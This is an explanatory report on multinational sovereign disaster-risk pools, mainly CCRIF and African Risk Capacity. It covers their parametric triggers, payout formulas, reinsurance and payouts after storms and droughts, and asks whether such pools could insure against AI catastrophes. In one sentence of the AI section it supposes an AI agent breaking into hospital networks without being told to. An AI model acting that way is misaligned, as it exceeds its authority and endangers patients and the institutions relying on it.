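# Multinational sovereign risk pools as models for international AI catastrophe cover

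## What is a sovereign risk pool?

A sovereign risk pool is an insurer owned by several states or run on their behalf. It sells those states disaster cover, keeps a joint reserve, and buys reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for the whole group. The existing pools cover storms, earthquakes, extreme rain, floods and drought. They are also a possible model for insuring against artificial intelligence (AI) catastrophes, a newer risk, because an AI accident or attack could cross borders and cost more than any one country can pay. It is far from obvious that the same design would work for AI.

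The idea for sovereign risk pools came from Hurricane Ivan, which cost the Caribbean more than $6 billion in 2004 (CCRIF, 2024). Grenada and the Cayman Islands each lost nearly twice their annual GDP. In response, the region's heads of government asked the World Bank to design an insurance scheme, and the Caribbean pool, CCRIF, opened in 2007. The World Bank's *Sovereign catastrophe risk pools* later counted four pools, which together protected about 40 low- and middle-income countries.

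| Pool | Region | Start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCRIF SPC (formerly the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility) | Caribbean; Central America since 2015 | 2007 |
| African Risk Capacity (ARC) | Africa | 2012; first policies in 2014 |
| Pacific Catastrophe Risk Insurance Company (PCRIC) | Pacific islands | 2016; a forerunner programme arranged cover from 2013 |
| Southeast Asia Disaster Risk Insurance Facility (SEADRIF) | South-East Asia | between 2017 and about 2020 |

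The last date is approximate. *Sovereign Climate and Disaster Risk Pooling* (World Bank, 2017) found no regional pool in Asia, and the World Bank described SEADRIF as newly established about fifteen years after Hurricane Ivan.

### Why a government with a treasury buys insurance

Most large states don't need such a pool. They can spread a loss over millions of taxpayers and borrow the rest, so a premium well above the average loss is poor value for them. In *Financial Protection of the State against Natural Disasters*, the World Bank specialists Ghesquiere and Mahul (2010) compare disaster losses in large and small economies. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion of direct damage in the United States, or 1.1 per cent of GDP, while Hurricane Ivan caused $889 million in Grenada, or 203 per cent of GDP. They recommend that even developing countries keep most disaster risk and insure only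 to cover swings that the budget cannot absorb or to get cash quickly.

Small states lack cash in the first weeks after a disaster. Their contingency budgets are usually around 2 per cent of spending and have to cover every kind of emergency. Vietnam has several times used up its contingency budget for the year before a major cyclone hit in November. Ministers can take money from other programmes, but this stalls projects that took years to prepare. Loans take time to negotiate, and many small islands are already heavily in debt. A storm can also make new borrowing more expensive. The World Bank cites a Standard & Poor's analysis in which a tropical cyclone could lower a country's credit rating by up to two notches.

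Foreign aid is cheap for the government that receives it, but unreliable. It tends to follow news coverage, and much of it arrives as food and materials, while the government still needs cash to run public services and pay its creditors. According to Ghesquiere and Mahul, only about 2 per cent of the immediate aid to Haiti after the January 2010 earthquake reached the government as cash.

The World Bank estimates that humanitarian aid takes roughly one to six months to arrive after a disaster, emergency loans and foreign bonds three to six, and a domestic bond issue three to nine. The kind of insurance the pools sell pays out within about two months. The state does not need the full cost of rebuilding immediately, because engineers must first design the new roads and hospitals and officials must put the work out to tender. Insurance therefore has to cover only a fairly small gap between the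 disaster and the arrival of slower money.

### Cash for the treasury, not compensation for victims

Seven days after Cyclone Pam struck Vanuatu in March 2015, the government had about $2 million from its Pacific policy. The Global Facility for Disaster Reduction and Recovery (GFDRR) reported that this was eight times the government's emergency provision and helped to fly medical staff to the worst-hit areas. The cyclone left a third of the population homeless and did damage worth more than 60 per cent of GDP. The payment worked well as emergency cash, but it was not designed as compensation and would have covered very little of the loss.

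The same holds for the other pools. CCRIF states that its founders did not set it up to cover all the losses on the ground. The money goes to the finance ministry, which decides how to spend it and must report on the spending within six months. A family that has lost its house has no claim on the pool, though it may benefit from how the government spends the payout. One CCRIF product, its fisheries policy, narrows this gap because the government names the fishers, crews and fish sellers in advance and the ministry passes the payout on to them. The international funds for oil-spill and nuclear damage, by contrast, are designed to compensate those who suffered the loss.

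### How a policy pays

Ordinary insurance is *indemnity cover*, which pays for the customer's actual loss after someone has assessed it. After a kitchen fire, for example, an adjuster inspects the damage and the insurer pays for repairs. Assessing a whole country's losses can take months or years. The pools mostly sell *parametric cover*, which pays according to a measured or modelled event. A simple version might pay an island $5 million whenever a hurricane crosses it with winds above an agreed speed.

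Such a policy pays only when a measurable condition, the *trigger*, is met. In the simple version, the trigger is the wind speed. The established pools base it on an estimate of the damage, called the *modelled loss*. They calculate this by feeding the wind, rain or ground shaking into a computer model that the insurer and government agreed on beforehand.

Suppose that an island's policy has an *attachment point* of $20 million, the loss at which payment begins, and an *exhaustion point* of $100 million, the loss at which payment reaches its maximum. If a storm's modelled loss is $15 million, the island receives nothing. At $60 million, it receives a share, called the *ceding percentage*, of the amount above $20 million. At $300 million, it receives the same amount as at $100 million and bears the rest of the loss itself. Members choose these points according to how rare an event they want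 to insure against. In the 2014/15 policy year, they set attachment points for cyclones at losses expected once in 10 to 30 years, and exhaustion points typically at losses expected once in 75 to 180 years (CCRIF, 2015).

Besides paying quickly, parametric cover helps limit *moral hazard*, the tendency of a party protected against a loss to take less care to prevent it. For example, a driver with full theft cover may stop locking the car. A parametric payout depends on the storm and on a model fixed in advance, so a government that strengthens its roofs after buying the policy collects just as much as one that neglects them.

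Paying out on a model's estimate creates *basis risk*, the chance that the payout differs from the real loss. If the model estimates a storm's damage at $18 million and the true damage is $60 million, the island in the example gets nothing. The model can also overestimate the damage and trigger a payout to a government that suffered little. CCRIF's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledge the problem and claim only that careful design reduces it.

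### How the pool pays

In all the pools, each member pays a yearly premium, a joint reserve covers the first losses, and reinsurers cover the excess. In the Caribbean pool, a member's premium depends directly on how much risk it transfers to the pool. Donors supplied starting capital to the Caribbean, African and Pacific pools as grants or interest-free loans.

An insurer's or pool's *retention* is the amount of claims it bears before its reinsurance pays. *Reinsurance* covers claims above that amount, so if a pool with a retention of $30 million owes $50 million, its reinsurers pay $20 million. CCRIF's retention was $63.0 million in 2024/25, according to the World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes' *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover Individual System Summary Updates* (2026). Pools can also raise protection from investors through a *catastrophe bond*, whose buyers earn interest but lose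 principal to the pool if a defined disaster occurs.

A pool's reserves and reinsurance may not cover everything it has promised to pay. In 2024/25, CCRIF had promised its members about $859 million of cover above the limit of its reinsurance. Its accumulated reserves were $141.2 million at the end of May 2026. CCRIF would owe the full $859 million only if enormous disasters struck many members in one year, and it plans to withstand any series of events with more than a 1-in-1,000 annual chance. Beyond that point, it would pay claims in proportion until the money ran out.

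Some schemes have a *backstop*, which is a commitment, usually from a government, to pay losses above what private insurers and the firms responsible can bear. For example, the Turkish state has promised liquidity to the national earthquake pool for homeowners if the pool's own funds cannot meet all claims.

Sharing a reserve makes catastrophe cover cheaper by reducing the capital needed to back it. Insurers collect modest premiums each year against a possible payout many times larger, so they must hold capital in reserve, and they charge customers for it. Ghesquiere and Mahul report that for a one-in-100-year risk the market often charges over four times the average annual loss. A group needs less capital than its members would need separately, provided that their disasters fall in different years. In a World Bank calculation for four developing regions, the one-in-200-year loss of the combined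 portfolio was about 45 per cent below the sum of the four regional figures. CCRIF's own estimate is that its members pay 35 to 50 per cent less than they would alone, though the price it uses for comparison is hypothetical.

That saving shrinks in a *common shock*, a single event that causes losses for many or all of a pool's members at once. Hurricane Beryl came close to being one in July 2024. The World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes lists payouts for Beryl totalling about $84.5 million, which went to four governments, two utilities and a tourist attraction. Still, most of CCRIF's Caribbean members collected nothing, and CCRIF was able to pay the rest.

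### Which money for which disaster

Insurance is one of several tools a finance ministry can use to pay for disasters. Specialists advise *risk layering*, which matches each source of money to a size of loss. Reserves and contingency budgets pay for smaller, frequent losses, such as floods that come every few years. Contingent credit, a loan approved before a disaster and drawn afterwards, covers medium losses. Costa Rica arranged a $65 million loan of this kind with the World Bank in September 2008 and drew about $15 million after an earthquake the following January. Insurance covers rare, severe events. Governments then fund long-term reconstruction largely through ordinary borrowing, budget money and aid, which they have time to arrange.

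Prices support this order less clearly than one might expect, because the rare events that governments are supposed to insure have the higher markup over the insurer's average cost. A policy that pays $10 million once in seven years costs the insurer an average of about $1.4 million a year, and by Ghesquiere and Mahul's multiples it would sell for nearly twice that. A policy that pays the same amount once in 100 years costs the insurer an average of $100,000 a year and would often sell for more than $400,000.

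Layering still makes sense because the other sources of money run short in the most severe disasters. Competing demands on the budget stop governments from building up large idle reserves. Lenders also cap contingent credit. The World Bank's limit was $500 million or 0.25 per cent of GDP, whichever was lower. Grenada's GDP was an estimated $440 million when Hurricane Ivan struck, so the limit for an economy that size would be roughly $1.1 million. For droughts in Ethiopia, a World Bank analysis found that combining reallocated budget, reserves and insurance could cut the average cost of the response by a quarter, compared with waiting for aid. Insurance saved the most in the most severe droughts.

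### From storms to AI

For insurance purposes, an AI catastrophe is a sudden, large loss caused by the failure, misuse or unauthorised action of AI systems. A faulty model could halt payments across several countries, criminals could use an AI model to shut down power grids, or an AI agent could break into hospital networks without being told to. The definition excludes slow harms, such as gradual job losses, because they do not create a sudden need for cash.

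Private insurers already struggle with risks of this kind. The OECD's *A framework for examining government-supported financial protection to respond to large-scale catastrophes* describes two of the difficulties. Insurers find it hard to price events that are rare, have little history or keep changing, such as a catastrophic cyber attack. They also need a lot of capital to cover risks that hit many customers at once, such as earthquakes, although reinsurers can reduce that need where the risk can be spread across the world.

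It is unclear whether a sovereign pool could spread AI losses among its members. A Caribbean hurricane does not damage countries in the Pacific, but a flaw in a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model on which firms build other products and services) might affect every member on the same day. It is also unclear whether anyone could measure such a loss quickly enough to trigger a payment. The Caribbean pool takes its storm data from the United States National Hurricane Center and its earthquake data from the United States Geological Survey, and it pays within 14 days. An AI pool would need a measurement that was available about as quickly and that its members and reinsurers trusted as much.

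## How does the Caribbean pool turn a storm into a payment?

The Caribbean governments that went to the World Bank after Hurricane Ivan got an insurer whose only job was to supply cash in the weeks after a disaster. The World Bank (2008) described this as liquidity insurance, meaning insurance that provides money a government can spend at once. Donors helped finance the insurer through a joint trust fund. According to CCRIF's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024), the pool started in 2007 with $70 million of capital and $500 million of cover. Its first members were 16 Caribbean governments. An earthquake that November led to the first claims, and CCRIF paid $528,021 to Dominica and $418,976 to Saint Lucia.

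The first policies used a much cruder method than today's. EQECAT, a firm that models catastrophes, estimated how often each of 20 countries should expect losses of a given size from cyclones and earthquakes, then condensed each country's results into a formula with two constants (CCRIF, 2023). The formula could not fit losses of every size equally well, so CCRIF told EQECAT to fit it most closely to disasters expected about once in 100 years. Smaller storms presumably got a rougher estimate. CCRIF later switched to models that estimate the damage place by place, and in 2015 it decided to develop and own them.

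### One company, separate reserves

CCRIF is legally based in the Cayman Islands. The Cayman Islands Government's *Finance Minister Meets With Cayman-Based Regional Parametric Insurer* describes it as a captive, an insurer that covers only its own members. It is also a *segregated portfolio company*, a single legal company divided into compartments, each with its own premiums, assets and claims. If one compartment runs out of money, its claimants cannot take the assets of another.

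CCRIF adopted this form in 2014 so that it could add new products and expand beyond the Caribbean. It now has six portfolios. One covers Caribbean governments against cyclones and earthquakes, another covers them against extreme rain, and a third covers Central American governments against all three hazards. The remaining portfolios are much smaller and cover fisheries, electric utilities and water utilities.

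The separation protects a Caribbean island from a disastrous year in Central America. It also reduces the savings from pooling, because a quiet year in one portfolio does not help pay claims in another. A storm pool that added AI cover could use the same legal form to protect its storm reserves from AI losses, and its existing members would probably insist on it.

CCRIF has only 15 full-time employees, under a board of seven and a chief executive, according to its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). Outside firms do much of the catastrophe modelling, arrange the reinsurance and manage the investments. CCRIF is a not-for-profit company, so it adds no profit margin to its premiums.

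### From wind speed to modelled loss

A cyclone claim begins with the National Hurricane Center's record of the storm's track and strength. CCRIF enters these data into its model, which calculates the highest wind speed and storm surge (sea water that the wind pushes ashore) at each location. The current version, SPHERA, does this in near real time.

The next input is *exposure*, the value of the property that the storm could damage. According to CCRIF's 2015 description, its earlier model divided each country into squares of about one kilometre and estimated the value of every type of asset in each square. Most members had never compiled such records, so the modellers inferred the values from population, economic and satellite data. They have to finish this work before the policy starts. An AI pool would need an equivalent, such as a register of which hospitals, banks and ministries depend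 on which AI models.

The model then converts wind and water into damage. Each type of asset has a curve that gives the repair cost, as a share of the replacement cost, for each wind speed or water depth. If one square contains $4 million of school buildings and the curve gives 10 per cent for the wind speed there, the modelled loss on those schools is $400,000. The country's modelled loss is the total across all insured asset types and all squares. In the 2015 version, this total counted only government losses, including damage to assets that the government would probably have to pay to rebuild.

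The cyclone policy covers wind and storm surge but not rain. Governments insure against rain with a separate policy, which has its own model, so one storm can produce two payouts or only one. When Hurricane Gonzalo hit Anguilla in October 2014, the modelled wind loss was below the cyclone policy's attachment point, so that policy paid nothing. The rainfall policy paid only if rainfall over two or three days exceeded 75 millimetres in at least 109 of Anguilla's 114 squares and the resulting modelled loss passed that policy's own attachment point. Gonzalo's rain exceeded 75 millimetres in all 114 squares, and Anguilla received $493,465.

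### The payout formula

Once CCRIF has the modelled loss, the rest is arithmetic. If the loss is below the attachment point, the payout is zero. Otherwise:

payout = ceding percentage × (the lesser of modelled loss and exhaustion point − attachment point)

A policy might have an attachment point of $50 million, an exhaustion point of $250 million and a ceding percentage of 20 per cent. If a storm's modelled loss is $150 million, the policy pays 20 per cent of the $100 million above the attachment point, or $20 million. The most it can pay is 20 per cent of the $200 million between the attachment and exhaustion points, or $40 million.

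| Modelled loss | Payout | Payout as a share of modelled loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $45 million | $0 | 0% |
| $60 million | $2 million | 3% |
| $150 million | $20 million | 13% |
| $250 million | $40 million | 16% |
| $400 million | $40 million | 10% |

Even if the model were perfectly accurate, this policy would cover at most 16 per cent of the loss from a single storm. The share peaks at the exhaustion point and falls for larger losses.

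Once a government has chosen the two points, the ceding percentage depends only on the premium, and a higher premium raises it. The most coverage a government could buy in 2015 was $100 million for each type of disaster, and the limit is now $200 million per policy.

In a year with several storms, each storm has to reach the attachment point by itself. The government in the example would therefore receive nothing for three storms with modelled losses of $45 million each, although the losses add up to $135 million. The maximum payout applies to the whole year, so two storms with modelled losses of $150 million each would use up the $40 million, and the government would receive nothing for a third.

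In 2017, CCRIF began offering optional features that relax both rules. Intelligent Insurer's *CCRIF expands cover and introduces new risk model for tropical cyclones* describes one that can provide a minimum payment when the modelled loss is below the attachment point. Another gives a government further cover in the same year after it has reached the limit. CCRIF included both at no extra cost in 2019/20.

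Most of the events that CCRIF monitors lead to no payment. In the 2024/25 policy year, which ran from June to May, it issued reports on 64 storms, rain events and earthquakes. The modelled loss was zero for 17 of them and below the attachment point for another 36. The remaining 11 led to payouts.

### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa crossed Jamaica in late October 2025. Insurance Journal reported that the government knew three days later that its cyclone policy would pay. On 31 October CCRIF announced a payout of $70.8 million, subject to a final check of the model's results. The rainfall calculation took longer because rain and its effects vary from place to place. On 6 November CCRIF confirmed a second payout of $21.1 million. Both payments arrived within 14 days of the storm.

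The cyclone payment was the largest single payout in CCRIF's history. Together, the two came to $91.9 million, more than three times what Jamaica had received for Hurricane Beryl the year before. (Jamaica also had a catastrophe bond, which Melissa triggered.)

The World Bank (2025) and the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) estimated the physical damage at $8.8 billion, or 41 per cent of Jamaica's GDP in 2024. CCRIF's two payouts, which totalled $91.9 million, covered about 1.04 per cent of that damage.

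Later estimates imply that CCRIF covered a similar or smaller share. The $8.8 billion excludes wider economic losses, such as lost tourism income. In March 2026 the Planning Institute of Jamaica put damage and losses together at $12.2 billion, as reported in Our Today's *Total loss and damage from Melissa estimated at US$12.2 billion*. CCRIF covered about 0.75 per cent of that. IDB's *Assessment of the Effects and Impacts of Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* (2026), published in May, gives a lower total of just over J$1.45 trillion, or about $9.1 billion at the exchange rate implied by the Planning Institute's figures. CCRIF's share of that total would be about 1 per cent.

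Infrastructure alone accounted for 33 per cent of the World Bank's damage estimate, or about $2.9 billion, and CCRIF's money would have covered only about 3 per cent of that $2.9 billion. This may be a fairer comparison than one with damage to the whole country, since the payment was to the government and private owners bore most of the cost.

### What CCRIF says the money is for

CCRIF presents its payouts as money to begin recovery, not to rebuild. Elizabeth Emmanuel, its head of corporate communications, said that parametric insurance was "not a silver bullet" and was often meant to "buy time" (The Gleaner, *CCRIF*, September 2026). She also mentioned steadying the government's budget. For Melissa, CCRIF listed food, water, shelter, medicine and urgent repairs among the possible uses.

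Payouts from 2024 show more clearly how governments spend the money, though the accounts come from CCRIF itself. Guatemala received $6.4 million after heavy rain in June. It put about half towards food and rescue equipment and split the rest equally between the health ministry, to respond to a dengue outbreak, and the defence ministry, to transport aid teams. Honduras received $4.7 million in November and bought food and bedding for about 212,000 people, or roughly $22 each. Panama spent part of its $26.7 million on road repairs.

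Some governments commit part of a payout to poor households in advance. The World Food Programme, a United Nations agency, helps pay for extra CCRIF cover on the condition that any payout from it goes through the country's welfare system. After Beryl, this arrangement directed $4.55 million of Grenada's $43.0 million payout and about $769,000 of Jamaica's $26.9 million through their welfare systems. The condition applies only to the extra cover, so the finance ministries could decide how to use the rest of each payout.

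### Payouts and members to date

CCRIF had made 82 payouts totalling $483 million by September 2026. Between 2007 and the autumn of 2015, it made 13 payouts totalling about $38 million, the largest of which was $8.6 million to Barbados after Hurricane Tomas in 2010. Events from June 2024 to October 2025 account for $215.4 million, or 45 per cent of the $483 million. Part of the increase comes from bad weather, but members have also increased their cover, from $0.5 billion in the first year to about $1.3 billion in 2024/25.

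In early July 2026 the World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes counted 39 members, of which 23 were governments:

| Type of member | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Caribbean governments | 19 |
| Central American governments | 4 |
| Electric utilities | 6 |
| Water utilities | 9 |
| Tourist attractions | 1 |

By September, The Gleaner reported a total of 40. Seven of the 19 Caribbean governments, including those of Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, run British or Dutch territories rather than independent states.

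CCRIF had 30 members in 2024/25. All its growth since then has come from utilities, and the number of governments has not changed. The policies can help the utilities themselves, as when Grenada's electricity company used a $9.3 million payout after Beryl to restore power. But utilities add little to the size of the pool, because they bought less than 3 per cent of its cover in 2024/25.

### Where the money comes from

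Members paid about $62 million in premiums in 2024/25 for $1.27 billion of cover, or roughly five cents per dollar. The four largest portfolios looked like this:

| Portfolio ($ million) | Premiums | Cover sold | Retention | Reinsurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caribbean cyclone and earthquake | 33.7 | 935.2 | 34.0 | 201.0 |
| Caribbean rainfall | 19.0 | 148.5 | 17.0 | 46.0 |
| Central America | 8.1 | 146.2 | 9.0 | 75.5 |
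| Caribbean electric utilities | 0.6 | 27.0 | 2.5 | 18.5 |

The water utilities' portfolio had a retention of $0.5 million, which brings the total to $63.0 million.

Caribbean governments paid almost 13 cents per dollar of rainfall cover, but less than four cents per dollar of cyclone and earthquake cover. Rainfall cover probably cost more mainly because it pays out more often. In 2014/15, members set their rainfall policies to start paying at losses expected once every five years, a much shorter interval than for cyclones.

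The retention and the reinsurance apply to a portfolio's total claims for the year. In the Caribbean cyclone and earthquake portfolio, CCRIF bore the first $34.0 million and its reinsurers the next $201.0 million. Above $235.0 million, CCRIF would have had to use its own capital again. It estimated the chance of claims reaching that level at about 1 in 700 in any year, and said it could pay more than $360 million from this portfolio.

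The annual report counts the $859 million of cover above the reinsurance as reinsurance. This appears to be a mistake, because the reinsurance purchases it lists total less than half that amount. Those purchases reinsured only about 27 per cent of the cover sold.

Hurricane Beryl produced about $61 million of claims on the Caribbean cyclone and earthquake portfolio. CCRIF's retention was $34.0 million, so reinsurers would have paid about $27 million. Caribbean rainfall claims came to $10.8 million, below the rainfall portfolio's retention, so CCRIF would have paid them all itself.

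CCRIF's rainfall policies in Central America had their own retention of $4.0 million and $30.5 million of reinsurance, enough for claims of up to $34.5 million. Three episodes of heavy rain between June and November 2024 led to $37.7 million of claims in Guatemala, Panama and Honduras. Unless one of those policies had separate reinsurance, CCRIF had to pay the last $3.2 million from its own funds. It reported paying every claim that year within 14 days.

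CCRIF had rated the $34.5 million as sufficient for all but roughly one year in 700, and that supposed rarity matters more than the size of the excess. One such year doesn't prove that the model underestimates rain, especially as CCRIF has several portfolios and any of them could have an unlucky year. But it is a reason to be cautious about such probabilities, even for rainfall, where modellers have long records. An AI pool would have to estimate its rare losses with much less data.

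Premiums and investment income have to rebuild the reserves after years like these. CCRIF had $221.5 million of combined capital at the end of May 2024 and $141.2 million of accumulated reserves two years later. The two terms may not cover the same things, so the true fall could be smaller than the $80 million difference. CCRIF was also lucky to have years of modest claims in which to build up capital before the expensive ones arrived. A new AI pool could not count on that. If its first large claim came in its second or third year, it would depend almost entirely on donors' money and reinsurance.

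## What do the African, Pacific and South-East Asian pools do differently?

African Risk Capacity (ARC) requires a spending plan from a government before selling it a policy, whereas governments in the Caribbean pool (CCRIF) can decide how to spend a payout after it arrives. ARC mainly insures against drought and bases its payouts on the cost of helping hungry people, while CCRIF's cyclone policy bases them on property damage. The Pacific and South-East Asian pools are much smaller, and each started in a different way.

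### A treaty and a company in Bermuda

ARC consists of two organisations. The ARC Agency belongs to the African Union and helps governments prepare for disasters. ARC Ltd is an insurance company that sells the policies and pays the claims.

African governments created the African Risk Capacity (ARC) agency by treaty. Delegates from 41 states met in Pretoria in November 2012 to finish the text. By ARC's count, 18 states signed on the last day and 15 signed later. The African Union's *Agreement for the Establishment of the African Risk Capacity (ARC) Agency* (2012) entered into force only in April 2020, almost six years after ARC sold its first policies. Burkina Faso, one of the pool's most regular early customers, had still not ratified it in July 2024, according to African Risk Capacity's *List of Countries Which Have Signed, Ratified/Acceded to the Agreement* (2024). ARC's ability to sell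 cover before ratification was complete is encouraging for an AI pool, which might also need to start long before every parliament had approved its treaty.

Under the treaty text published by African Risk Capacity (ARC, 2024), ministers from the member states meet at least once a year and take the main decisions. A Governing Board supervises the agency between meetings. Five of its seven or eight voting members must come from states that currently hold ARC policies, so people from countries with premiums at stake hold most of the votes.

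ARC Ltd is a mutual, owned by its members. African Risk Capacity's *About ARC Ltd* lists the members as the governments that have bought a policy in a given year and the providers of its capital. African states are supposed to own all of it eventually. Bermuda's economic development minister told parliament that the island had been chosen over Switzerland as the company's home (Gibbons, 2014, *Launch of the African Risk Capacity Insurance Company*). The treaty lets the insurer stay outside Africa until an African country offers equally favourable laws.

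### From rainfall to the cost of relief

ARC's software, Africa RiskView, starts with satellite estimates of rainfall. It combines these with information about local crops and farming to estimate how badly a lack of rain will hurt the harvest. It then uses data on how vulnerable the population is to estimate how many people are affected. The modelled loss is the estimated cost of helping them.

Suppose that the software estimates 600,000 people affected and that relief costs $50 a person. The modelled loss is $30 million. If the policy's attachment point is $20 million, the government receives a share of the $10 million above it.

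National experts adapt the software to their country before the government buys cover. Their choices can determine the outcome of a claim, as Malawi found in 2015/16, when the model used a different crop variety from the one farmers had planted. Under the treaty, member governments get the software free, so they can also use it for early warning.

ARC's drought cover is expensive because it pays often. *The Future of Disaster Risk Pooling for Developing Countries* (Martinez-Diaz, Sidner and McClamrock, 2019) reports that Senegal's policy started to pay at droughts expected once every four years, and other members' policies at droughts expected once every five. Kenya paid $9 million for $30 million of cover, or 30 cents per dollar of cover, and Malawi paid about 16 cents. Caribbean governments paid almost 13 cents for rainfall cover in 2024/25. Under risk layering, governments would use reserves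 or contingent credit for such frequent droughts, but the study found that poorer governments tend to have fewer of these tools.

Drought also develops more slowly than a hurricane, which passes in a day or two. A crop can still recover or fail late in the season, so ARC's standard policy pays after the harvest. A newer kind, called anticipatory cover, pays earlier if the first months of the season are too dry. The Intra-ACP Disaster Risk Reduction Programme's *Enabling Early Drought Response Through Anticipatory Insurance* describes a trial in Malawi and Zambia in which ARC finished the early calculation three months before the season ended. ARC Ltd promised to transfer the money within two weeks of confirming a payout.

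### A spending plan before a policy

A government must write a contingency plan before it can buy cover, setting out what it will do in a drought and how it will spend the insurance money. ARC's Governing Board sets the standards for these plans, approves each one and can act against a government that breaks its plan. The government also needs a Certificate of Good Standing, which confirms that it has followed ARC's rules. ARC can withdraw this certificate.

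Other members review each plan before ARC approves it, according to KfW, Germany's state development bank. Officials who have run drought relief are likely to notice when a plan would not work. They also have a reason to be strict, since a badly spent payout could put donors off the whole pool. But other members will review their plans too, which may make them lenient.

When a drought triggers a payout, the government finalizes its plan to fit the emergency. In 2024 Zambia planned six months of cash transfers for 92,515 households in 14 districts (African Risk Capacity, 2024). The government received just under $10 million, so each household could get at most about $108, or $18 a month.

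A plan does not guarantee a fast payout. Gale and Delaney (2026), in *ARC to 'draw lessons' after Ghana payout takes seven months*, report that a 2025 payout took seven months to reach Ghana's drought victims. Insurance is supposed to arrive faster than humanitarian aid, but this payout was slower than most such aid.

Preparation also did not reliably lead to a purchase. In 2019, 14 countries had contingency plans and 11 held certificates, but only three had signed policies for that year. Martinez-Diaz and colleagues partly blame the weak involvement of finance ministries, which usually have to approve the premium. In Ghana, the disaster agency did the preparation and then struggled to interest the finance ministry in buying cover.

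An AI pool could require a similar plan. It might set out how a government would keep hospitals and welfare payments running if the AI systems behind them failed. The finance ministry would need to be involved from the start.

### Cover for aid agencies

Under a programme called Replica, ARC Ltd also sells policies to aid agencies on behalf of a country. These are designed to match or add to the government's own cover, but the payout goes to the agency. The World Food Programme (WFP) says it bought $38 million of Replica cover for ten African countries in 2024.

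After Zimbabwe's 2024 drought, the government received $16.8 million, WFP $6.1 million and Start Network, a group of aid organisations, $8.9 million (Artemis' *ARC pays $11.6m as drought triggers Malawi’s parametric insurance*). Almost half of the payout therefore went to aid organisations rather than the treasury. ARC Ltd confirmed a guaranteed minimum before the final figure was known, and WFP used this assurance to pay for food and begin handing it out early.

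An agency can also insure a hazard that the government has left uncovered. African Risk Capacity's *ARC makes a combined parametric insurance payout of $5.4 million* (2025) reports that in Mozambique the government received about $1.8 million for drought, while WFP received $400,000 for drought and $3.1 million for Cyclone Chido.

Replica does not reduce basis risk if both policies depend on the same model. If the model fails to detect a drought, neither the government nor the agency receives a payout.

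### What donors pay for

Britain and Germany supplied ARC Ltd's starting capital as 20-year interest-free loans of about $95 million (Insurance Journal (2015)). Their full commitments were larger, at £90 million and €50 million respectively, according to UNEP FI's *Company Profile*. ARC needed the capital almost immediately, because Senegal, Mauritania and Niger collected $26.1 million between them in its first policy year. Unlike CCRIF, ARC had large payouts early on, but it survived because donors had paid in so much at the start.

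ARC's founders decided not to subsidise premiums, so African governments had to pay them themselves. Seven countries bought cover in 2015/16. Three signed policies in 2018/19, but by August 2019 only The Gambia had paid. ARC Ltd often left policies in force when governments did not pay, and it later wrote off many of the premiums.

Five of the eight states that had ever bought cover had dropped out by then:

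| State | Payouts received | Reasons that Martinez-Diaz and colleagues give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kenya | None | Local droughts in two years did not trigger a payout; elections |
| Malawi | $8.1 million, paid late | The disputed claim of 2015/16 |
| Mali | None | None specific to Mali |
| Mauritania | $8.7 million | A change of government interrupted renewal |
| Niger | $3.3 million | It could not raise the premium |

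Subsidies would probably have kept Niger, one of the world's poorest countries, in the pool, but they might not have kept Kenya, which had managed to pay $18 million over two years and left without receiving a payout.

In 2018 ARC and the African Development Bank started a subsidy scheme, the Africa Disaster Risks Financing Programme (ADRiFi). The subsidy initially covered up to half of a country's premium and was meant to fall to zero by the fifth year. To qualify, a government had to hold a Certificate of Good Standing, pay the rest of the premium and commit to buying cover for five years. It could pay its share with cheap finance from the development bank, so the money did not necessarily come from its taxpayers. Nine countries had asked to join by August 2019, but many had already committed their development bank money for 2017–19 and had to wait until 2020.

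The scheme has since helped 16 countries with training and premiums, according to ReliefWeb's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million*. Canada, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States have paid into it, and Germany runs a separate premium fund through KfW. Malawi rejoined the pool, and ARC Ltd's premiums grew to $48.6 million in 2025. That growth came partly from subsidies and partly from new cover for cyclones and floods. ARC now also has a policy for epidemics.

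It is too early to say whether members will stay without help. Zambia paid its 2024/25 premium from its own budget, but Senegal and Niger had to leave the trial of anticipatory cover because they could not find enough money for the premiums.

Caribbean and Pacific governments received help with premiums earlier. Some paid with cheap finance from the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. The Netherlands gave Sint Maarten a grant for its joining fee and two years of premiums. Honduras got a World Bank loan in 2014 for seven years of premiums, but an economic crisis kept it out of CCRIF at the time. Panama joined without support. Martinez-Diaz and colleagues doubt that borrowing to pay premiums is wise, because insurance does not earn the money to repay the loan. They recommend that governments always pay at least a small part of the premium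 themselves, so that ministers and parliaments have to discuss the risk each year.

### The southern African drought of 2023/24

El Niño caused a severe drought across southern Africa in early 2024. ARC paid out about $62 million, including the money for aid agencies. Zimbabwe's share was $31.8 million, Zambia's $13.3 million, Malawi's $11.6 million and Mozambique's $5.5 million. Two years earlier, Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe had together received $20.9 million (Insurance Journal (2024)).

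ARC's payouts met only a small part of the need. Zimbabwe's president said that his country required $2 billion in aid (DW's *Zimbabwe declares national disaster amid El Nino drought* (2024)), and ARC covered 1.6 per cent of that. Malawi's president appealed for $446.7 million for drought and floods (Xinhua's *Malawian president appeals for aid amid drought, flooding* (2024)), of which ARC covered 2.6 per cent. WFP's *Devastating drought and floods in Southern Africa* reports that Southern African leaders also launched a regional appeal for $5.5 billion. All four countries' payouts together equalled about 1.1 per cent of it. These percentages are close to the 1 per cent of damage that CCRIF covered in Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa, although aid appeals do not measure damage.

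ARC's director general, Ibrahima Cheikh Diong, accepted that the payouts were small but said that they would arrive well before money from the World Bank and others (Insurance Journal (2024)). It is less clear that this happened in Malawi, where the government had already raised $21.6 million towards its appeal by 30 April. ARC handed over the cheque for the government's $11.2 million on 2 August, more than four months after Malawi had declared a disaster. ARC may have transferred the money some time before the ceremony, but four months is still much longer than CCRIF's 14 days.

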